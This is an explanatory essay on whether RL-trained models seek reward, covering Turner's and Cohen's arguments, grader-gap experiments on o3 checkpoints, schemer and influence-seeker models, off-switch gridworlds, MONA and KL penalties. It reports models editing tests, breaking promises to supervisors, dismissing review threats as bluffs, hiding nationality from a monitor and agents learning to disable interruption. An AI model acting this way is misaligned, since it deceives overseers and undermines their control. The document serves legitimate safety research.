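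These were small networks that started from random weights, and the results are nearly a decade old. A language model can learn that disasters are bad without causing one, because its pretraining text describes many. Saunders and colleagues expected model-based agents to have a similar advantage, much as chemists know to avoid a dangerous substance that nobody has ever touched. But a model that knows an outcome is bad may still not reliably avoid it. If developers keep training a model on tasks where the danger never comes up, they need to check that it still avoids the danger afterwards.

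## Do trained policies pursue reward itself?

A model may cheat on programming tests only to pass them. Cohen's argument for catastrophe depends on an agent that pursues the reward signal itself and would take control of whatever delivers it. Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that policy-gradient training is unlikely to produce such an agent. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would rather get its reward and leave the room dirty than clean the room and get no reward.

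### What an update strengthens

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward signal. In 2022, many people took this to mean that a trained agent would pursue reward almost by definition. Turner thought they were confusing the effect of an update, which makes sampled actions more or less likely, with the trained network's goals.

In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot drops a can into the bin, its network is probably processing information about cans, bins and how to move its arm. The update strengthens whichever parts of that processing made the action likely, and none of them has to be about the button.

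Later, the robot might work out that the button causes the updates. It could then press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again, but nothing in its training has made it want to. If its goal is to clear rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because the updates would turn it into a robot that clears less rubbish.

Turner argued that when training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, it selects for wanting reward no more strongly than for everything else that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a bin, and the bin is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching bins and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes.

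Turner accepted that reward could become a goal. If a network is already processing something like "this will get me reward" when it acts, the update strengthens that processing too. He expected such motives to exist but to stay secondary, because an agent would learn to care about its tasks first.

### Cohen's reply

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replied that an agent can't be extremely good at collecting reward in general without trying to collect it. His main example is the agent described earlier that has to work out how to score in a series of new video games. His opponents answered that the agent could, like people, start with a guess about what counts as success and revise it during play. Cohen said this amounts to trying to collect reward if reward is the measure of success.

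The network trained on the switching bandit supports part of Cohen's case. If someone rigged the machine to report wins on an arm that paid nothing, the frozen network would settle on that arm, because the reported payouts are its only evidence. Training on tasks with unknown payoffs can therefore produce a policy that follows a reward signal even when the signal is false. But this network can't alter the reports and doesn't need to represent where they come from, so it is still very different from the agent Cohen describes.

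Cohen expects a broadly trained agent to try the same strategy in other settings and find that it works there too. How likely this is depends on what training contains. A language model normally doesn't see its score, so it can benefit from guessing in advance what the grader will accept, and training might strengthen that habit.

Turner also supported his view by noting that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system. Cohen pointed out that this is weak evidence about reinforcement learners unless people's motives come only from reinforcement learning, and he thinks they plainly don't. For example, most people feel sexual attraction before they have had any experience that could have reinforced it. He suspects that other instincts cancel out the urge to cheat the reward system. His objection weakens the comparison with people, but Turner's argument about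 what an update strengthens doesn't depend on that comparison.

### What pretraining changes

In 2025, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started pursuing it early in training, before it had learned anything about reward. This applies to a robot trained from random weights, but a pretrained language model has already learned about reward, graders and reinforcement learning from text when reinforcement learning begins. Turner had said in 2022 that he hadn't analysed pretrained models, and he now accepts that training could strengthen their existing reward-related thoughts.

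Suppose a very simple policy computes the logit for an action by adding up the weights of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. All the weights start at 0. The feature "this is rubbish and that is the bin" has a strength of 1, and "the grader would approve of this" has a strength of $x$. REINFORCE changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength. If $x$ is 0, the grader feature's weight stays at 0. If $x$ is 0.5, the weight grows half as fast as the other one, and because the feature is also half as strong, it adds a quarter as much to the logit. When the two features favour different actions, the policy would still usually put the rubbish in the bin, but the grader's approval would have some effect on its choice.

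Turner gave two more reasons why he thought reward optimization was more likely than he once had. Models may learn from their training text the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and then act it out. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, by instructing or training it to.

Turner still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He regards nearly all the cheating observed in language models as *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. In *reward optimization*, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner notes that the model in Denison and colleagues' experiment hardly ever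 edited its reward code. The term "reward hacking" has covered both behaviors since 2016, and he blames it for many readers' belief that the widespread cheating had already proved him wrong.

The boundary is not always clear. Hard-coding an answer leaves the tests unchanged, but a model that edits the test file changes part of the mechanism that computes its reward, even if it does so only to pass the tests.

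Turner turned his view into two predictions that evidence could refute. The first fails if a credible published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
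- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

His other prediction is about where such behaviour would come from. It fails only if the first prediction fails and there is also evidence that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype. That evidence could be a replication in a model trained on no text about AI, a result that persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or a credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

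### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning can't settle whether it pursues reward for its own sake. Turner points out that "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in books. It might also be sincere, with the model treating reward as either a means or an end. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore looked for an experimental way to measure the motive.

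Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour. The researchers changed them by fine-tuning rather than prompting, because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise a test. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, written as though the new belief were true. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

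Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show that it pursues reward. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain programming style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law favored one style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

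The researchers solved this by setting the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards a feature $f$ and the developer wants the opposite, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the *grader gap* as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

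where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses $f$ in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100, one that ignored both parties would have a gap of 0, and one that always followed the developer would have a gap of −100.

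### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots, or *checkpoints*, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI used this run only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the model it released.

The researchers used three choices of programming style that don't affect how well a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. The preferences came from four sources: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. These sources form six pairs, so with three styles and two directions the researchers needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of programming task and measured the gap in log-odds. On this scale, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent is larger than one from 50 to 60, because the first rise halves the number of exceptions.

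In all three pairs that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. In the other three pairs, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone the documents described, because that should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and the law. The shift towards the grader was strong on short Python problems but much weaker on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

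Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The new documents told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

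| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing the ones about finishing the task, so those documents did little to make it less honest. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This honesty isn't very reassuring, since it may last only as long as the belief. A similar difference between early and late checkpoints appeared in a test where the model was pressured to falsify reports to a regulator.

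### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and then tried to recover each model's loyalty from its gaps. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three kinds of task, it indicated that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model. This is plausible because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with, but the method still failed to find a known loyalty in some settings.

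They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning until they passed programming tasks by editing the tests. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's separate impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and did so more openly. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models used, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader.

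The study covers only one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents substantially before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model might therefore mean only that the documents had failed to influence it. The size of any single gap could also depend on how convincing the two sets of documents were. The gap's growth across checkpoints is better evidence, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

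It is also unclear how much the considerations set against the grader mattered to the model. A model without safety training has had little reason to follow OpenAI's leadership on quotation marks, so choosing the grader over the leadership doesn't show that the model puts the grader above everything else. The promise is a better test because honesty matters in its own right, and in that test the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader.

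Evidence from other companies' models points the same way but is weaker. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal pattern for a grader lowered its reward in training. But Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation.

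### The wrong kind of number

An earlier experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, used a much simpler conflict. The model had to give a number, and a stray field in the prompt hinted that an odd number would earn the reward, even though the instructions called for something else. The experiment compared checkpoints from early and late in o3's capabilities training with the released model.

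The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two, however the researchers phrased the instructions. It didn't follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint worked through the code in its reasoning and still followed the hint.

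The model sometimes still followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. Its reasoning went back and forth between so many possibilities that it is hard to tell what it believed. OpenAI had the same difficulty in other tests of a late checkpoint, and sometimes couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

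### Do the results meet Turner's conditions?

None of these experiments refutes Turner's first prediction. The model didn't have to choose between the reward and the task in the promise test, which looks close to a refutation because the late checkpoint followed the grader 87 per cent of the time. In that case, the grader was supposed to reward finishing the task. The model didn't have to choose in the style tests either, because a program could do its job with either kind of quotation mark.

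The number experiment does set reward against what the user asked for. But it uses only one kind of prompt, the rate depended heavily on the wording, and choosing an odd number doesn't interfere with the reward signal. Redwood's models come closer to interfering, since they edited the tests that determined their reward. However, nobody has shown that those models would choose reward over a completed task in many different settings.

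The condition about standard training is the easiest to meet. The o3 checkpoints came from a real capabilities run, and the invented documents changed the checkpoints' beliefs but contained no instruction to seek reward. As of October 2026, the published evidence seems not to have refuted either prediction, because the second can't be refuted before the first is.

Turner's conditions are demanding, though, and a model can be untrustworthy without coming close to meeting them. A policy that breaks a promise when it thinks the grader will approve is more dangerous the more capable it is, whether or not it would ever tamper with its reward. The o3 results also count against the expectation that reward-related motives will stay minor, since reinforcement learning appears to have strengthened them considerably in at least one large model.

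### Motives that earn the same reward

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a way to think about which motives training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops it by following the consequences of an action. A good action earns reward, the reward strengthens the pattern of thought that produced the action, and that pattern has more influence on what the model does after training. An agent could want any of these things, or something it could get by having that influence. If these motives lead to the same actions during training, the updates don't favour one over another.

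*Fitness-seekers* are agents that want to do well in this process of selection. The classic case wants reward in the current episode. Another kind, the *influence-seeker*, wants its way of thinking to be the one that developers deploy, even if it has to give up some reward. A *schemer* also tries to get through training and be deployed, but only as a means to some long-term goal. A jumble of narrower drives could score equally well too. Each kind of agent should react differently when circumstances change:

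| What the agent wants | Ordinary task with a good grader | Grader rewards something developers don't want | Open offer of maximum reward for misbehaving, in a test that could lead to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what developers intend | Does the task | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reward in this episode | Does the task | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Influence after training | Does the task | Follows the grader if this helps it survive selection | Refuses |
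| A long-term goal that requires influence | Does the task | Follows the grader if this helps it survive selection | Refuses |

The grader gap is a test of the third column. It can show which agents follow the grader but not why, which Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open in their definition. The last column describes what Redwood calls an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment and see what it does. An agent that cares only about current reward should take the offer, but an influence-seeker or a schemer should behave just like an aligned model.

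Even this test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train a model to stop failing honest tests, it might just learn not to believe the offers. Redwood also worries that removing easily noticed reward-seekers could leave influence-seekers, which are much harder to notice.

The number experiment led to a dispute of this kind. One reader argued that it worked like an honest test, since a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for such a trivial reward. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that even a schemer might have little to lose, because the checkpoint had never been trained to seem aligned and a company wouldn't retrain a model from scratch over such minor misbehaviour. The researcher doubted that this model had a secret long-term plan, but only because it wasn't capable enough to carry one out.

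The difference in motive matters for safety. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an agent that wants reward only in the current episode usually takes little to satisfy, and it would report another copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned reward. An influence-seeker has more reason to be patient and to hide misbehaviour that might get the model withdrawn. Redwood expects that even the safer kinds would become dangerous if they were capable enough to take what they wanted by force, or if a long deployment gave them more ambitious goals.

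Schemers may have a disadvantage in training because they need an extra step of reasoning, from their long-term goal to the value of doing well now. Training never rewards that step separately, so it might fade and leave an agent that wants influence for its own sake.

Details of the training algorithm can also favour one motive over another. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble returns 2 on average, so an agent that wanted the highest expected return would take it. With a baseline of 1, the gamble's advantage is −1 nine times in ten and +19 once. Under PPO, clipping stops changing an action's probability once it has moved by about 20 per cent, however large the advantage. If each batch contains one gamble and enough steps to reach that limit, PPO makes the gamble less likely in nine batches out of ten, and the capped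 increase after a win is too small to make up for it. Redwood suggests that clipping could therefore favour patterns that aim at being reinforced over patterns that aim at high returns, although an agent might equally come to value very large returns less.

### When reward-seeking should win

If several motives can earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on which one training strengthens fastest. *Physics of RL* models this mathematically by sorting a policy's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use a direct skill for the task. In the model, the kind that scores better becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice.

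In a single environment, reasoning about reward can beat the direct skill in two ways. It can start with a higher score and keep its lead because the direct skill improves slowly, or it can start with the same score and improve faster. When there are more environments, practice in one also helps in others. Reasoning about what a grader will score highly could be useful almost anywhere, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere. The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills do.

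The simple policy with the rubbish and the grader behaves in a similar way. Let it train equally on $N$ kinds of task, each with its own task feature of strength 1, while the grader feature has strength $x$ in all of them. Each task's weight grows only during practice on that task, but the grader's weight grows during all of it. The grader feature's push is then $N x^2$ times that of the task feature, so the two are equal when $N = 1/x^2$:

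| Initial strength of the grader feature | Kinds of task needed for an equal push |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |

A weaker starting tendency only raises the amount of variety needed. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship in its more complicated model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations where the environments differed in how similar they were to each other and how easy to learn.

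These predictions depend on some doubtful assumptions. One is that getting better at a task directly doesn't help with attempts that involve reasoning about reward. But knowing that a grader rewards correct proofs is little use to a policy that can't write one. If reward-seeking only adds reasoning to the direct skill, training may not favour it. Arithmetic and careful checking also transfer between tasks, so training on varied tasks might strengthen those skills instead of reward-seeking.

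The grader gap grew during o3's training, which fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't vary the number of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes varying that number when training small language models whose initial tendency to reason about reward is known. If the prediction is right, a weaker initial tendency should be enough for reward-seeking to take over in models trained on more kinds of task.

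## Does the choice of algorithm change the danger?

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, has said that he knows of no safety-relevant difference between PPO and REINFORCE, except that PPO works better in practice. If he is right, a developer can't make an agent much safer by swapping one policy-gradient algorithm for another, and we can learn something about one algorithm from evidence about another.

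A direct test would train copies of one network on the same tasks with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO until they earned equal reward, then compare how often they cheat, pursue the wrong goal or follow the grader. None of the safety experiments described so far did this. The indirect evidence mostly favours Gwern's view, because problems have appeared under several algorithms. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin after PPO training, the *Pong* agent forgot its penalty under A3C, and Llama learned to cheat and became misaligned under GRPO. The main reason for doubt is Redwood's suggestion that clipping could favour some motives over others.

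PPO's clipping only discourages large changes within one batch, so it doesn't rule out a drift into strange behaviour over many batches. If an action starts with a probability of one in a million and becomes 20 per cent more probable with every batch, it reaches 50 per cent after 72 batches, whereas R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates.

Policy gradients differ more clearly from other kinds of reinforcement learning. Developers can also change which rewards count towards an action, or penalize the policy for moving away from the base model.

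### When a supervisor overrides the agent

A person who watches a robot learn may sometimes stop it and substitute a safer action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked what different algorithms learn from this. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and probabilities for the next state. They added one more element,

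$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which is the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a supervisor, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. They call the extended model a *modified-action Markov decision process*. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do elsewhere before deciding whether to step in.

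In the main example, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

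Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will take the best action at the next step. *Sarsa* instead uses a next action drawn from the agent's current behaviour. Its "virtual" version uses the action that the policy would have chosen, and its "empirical" version uses the action that actually happened. *Evolution strategies* try out variations of the whole policy and move towards those with the highest total reward. The average returns below follow from the rules of the example:

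| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (What the designer wants) | Real | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

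Q-learning ignores the supervisor. It learns that exploiting the flaw in the reward is worth 3 outside the test, and when the supervisor aborts the task, it attributes the −3 to aborting. Evolution strategies found the most dangerous policy, which behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

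They didn't run a policy-gradient algorithm on this example, but the derivation of REINFORCE suggests what would happen. It drops the terms for the environment on the assumption that they don't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. That assumption is false here, since the chance of an override in reality depends on what the policy does in simulation, and REINFORCE leaves out this effect. With a separate logit for every action in every state, it would learn to exploit the flaw in simulation, because that earns 1 instead of 0 there. Reality would then nearly always end in an abort, so it should learn to choose the simulation, like empirical Sarsa. In a neural network, the two situations would share weights, which would make the result harder to predict.

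*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* includes one experiment with REINFORCE, in an appendix, which shows how badly the algorithm can do when its gradient omits the policy's effect on the supervisor. The task is a slot machine with three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the supervisor tends to pick whichever arms the policy makes least likely. A policy that chose evenly would average 0. Evolution strategies averaged 0.55 by favouring the worst arm, so that the supervisor usually picked a better one. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46. REINFORCE is therefore not a pure reward maximizer when overseers react to the policy itself.

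### The off switch

An off switch usually responds to where the agent is or what it has done. In that case REINFORCE's gradient is correct, which is less reassuring because the agent can learn to avoid being switched off.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a task of this kind. The agent walks to a goal through a square where a supervisor stops it half the time, unless it first presses a button that prevents this. Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa took such interventions into account and Q-learning ignored them. They thought this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy* learning), while Q-learning learns about the best policy (*off-policy* learning).

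When Langlois and Everitt repeated the task, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning and virtual Sarsa didn't. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, like empirical Sarsa, so the on-policy distinction can't explain the results. Whether an algorithm learns to disable the switch depends on whether its estimates of future reward include the effects of the override.

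Policy-gradient methods include the effect of interruptions in the returns they learn from. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, the agent is interrupted half the time on the direct route, and a detour to a button that disables interruption reduces the return by 0.1. The direct route returns 0.5 on average and the detour 0.9, so REINFORCE makes the detour more likely. Q-learning values the direct route at 1, as if interruptions never happened, so it doesn't learn to take the detour. PPO and GRPO should behave like REINFORCE here, provided interruptions occur during training and reduce the agent's reward.

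A developer could discard interrupted episodes, but the effect depends on the baseline. Without a baseline, an interrupted episode with a return of 0 doesn't change the weights, so discarding it makes no difference and the policy still learns to press the button. If the baseline is the average return of the remaining episodes, training favours the direct route, because its return is 1 and the detour's is 0.9.

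Ignoring interventions can also be unsafe. In another of the 2017 tasks, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves become random. The algorithms that ignored the off switch drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it. A designer may want an agent to ignore a supervisor's override but still account for damage to its own controls.

### Rewarding one step at a time

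Disabling an off switch brings an agent reward only later, so an algorithm that gave actions no credit for later rewards wouldn't reinforce it. Lowering the discount factor, $\gamma$, reduces this credit. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$, for about 0.003 per cent with $\gamma = 0.9$, and for nothing with $\gamma = 0$. Language-model training usually doesn't discount at all, so the final score reinforces an early step that made a later cheat possible.

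The obvious problem with $\gamma = 0$ is that the agent learns nothing about useful preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way round this. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) An overseer judges how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, and training then picks the policy

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big[\, r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \,\big],$$

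where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, and rewards from later steps don't count.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn a reward of 1, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then earns 1 on easy tests but only 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA credits that step with 1 in either case, so it doesn't reinforce easy tests over thorough ones.

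Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using policy gradients. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that scored well on them. The programs it wrote after MONA training earned less of the training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The comparison is a little artificial, because the researchers first prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

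In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the data, cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor rarely penalized it. After training with MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

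The third task was closer to Cohen's camera. An agent in a small grid could push a box in front of a camera and then collect two rewards for work that should have earned one. An agent that planned over a long horizon blocked the camera, but one trained with MONA didn't. In this task, the agent calculated its plan directly instead of learning through policy gradients.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided the loan, the model learned to pass nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checked for the expected tests and hard-coded the answers. MONA can't remove a goal that the model already has from pretraining, because it only takes away the training incentive for multi-step plans.

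Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that seemed good would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect most cheating and fix the reward. They proposed it for agents whose plans people can't reliably judge. But a developer who used MONA on such agents would give up the strategies that make them most valuable, so competition would probably discourage its use.

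### Incentives that come back

A short horizon in the update rule doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that could do better by changing their future situation, even though their designers didn't want them to change it. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if enough training would teach the learner to act on it.

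One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next by 3. An agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ is optimized only for the current reward, so it should defect. Over many rounds, though, always cooperating yields about 2 per round, while always defecting yields nothing.

Ordinary learners behaved as intended, but they failed the test at high rates when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This outer process compares learners after many rounds, so it can favour cooperation even though each learner's own updates don't. Q-learning also sometimes failed the test, so an algorithm that ignores an off switch isn't necessarily short-sighted in other ways.

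Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that acts to increase future rewards then leaves those rewards to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated content recommender, where population-based training had produced larger changes in users' interests.

Language-model developers also run an outer process when they compare training runs and keep the settings and checkpoints that do best. This selection is much weaker than gradient training, since choosing the best of 32 runs supplies at most 5 bits of information. But it could still undo some of the protection from a method such as MONA if developers chose runs by their long-term results.

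### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers can also try to keep the policy close to one they already trust. The usual method is the KL penalty, which changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is measured in *nats* (about 1.44 bits each) and is large if the new policy often gives answers that the base model would rarely give. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, which is

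$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy therefore starts from the base model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the base model would try a harmful trick once in a million answers, the trick earns 1 and everything else earns 0:

| $\beta$ | Factor in the trick's favour | Probability of the trick after ideal training |
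|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the trick from rare to almost certain. But if honest answers earned a reward of 0.9, the trick's advantage would be only 0.1, and its probability would stay below one in 100,000 even with $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty protects well against tricks that earn slightly more than honest answers, but poorly against those that earn much more.

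### How a small departure can be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty has a deeper weakness, because the base model only imitates the people whose behaviour we trust. If the imitator gives a small probability to something those people would never do, an agent can do it while staying close to the imitator.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any explanation of how a person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves the same way until some new event, then does whatever earns the most reward. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. The imitator must therefore keep giving some probability to the switch.

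The probability that the imitator gives to the switch depends on the length of the extra description. If it takes 15 bits to specify the event, the reward and the search for a good plan, that probability is at least about 1 in 32,768. An agent can then wait for the event and adopt the near-optimal plan while adding only 15 bits, or about 10 nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator. This amount stays the same however long the agent follows the plan. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly.

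The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so researchers tested part of the argument on a real model. They used PPO to train a policy based on Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher in a conversation. Another copy of Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers set a strict limit on the teacher's total KL divergence over a conversation of up to 256 tokens, instead of penalizing the divergence.

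With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This usually made the student say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a safe, neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance at the start, after which staying silent used little more, because Mixtral assigns high probability to an established pattern continuing. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, chose the base model's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time.

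A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who stays silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". The base model had probably overestimated how often people behave this way, and training exploited the error.

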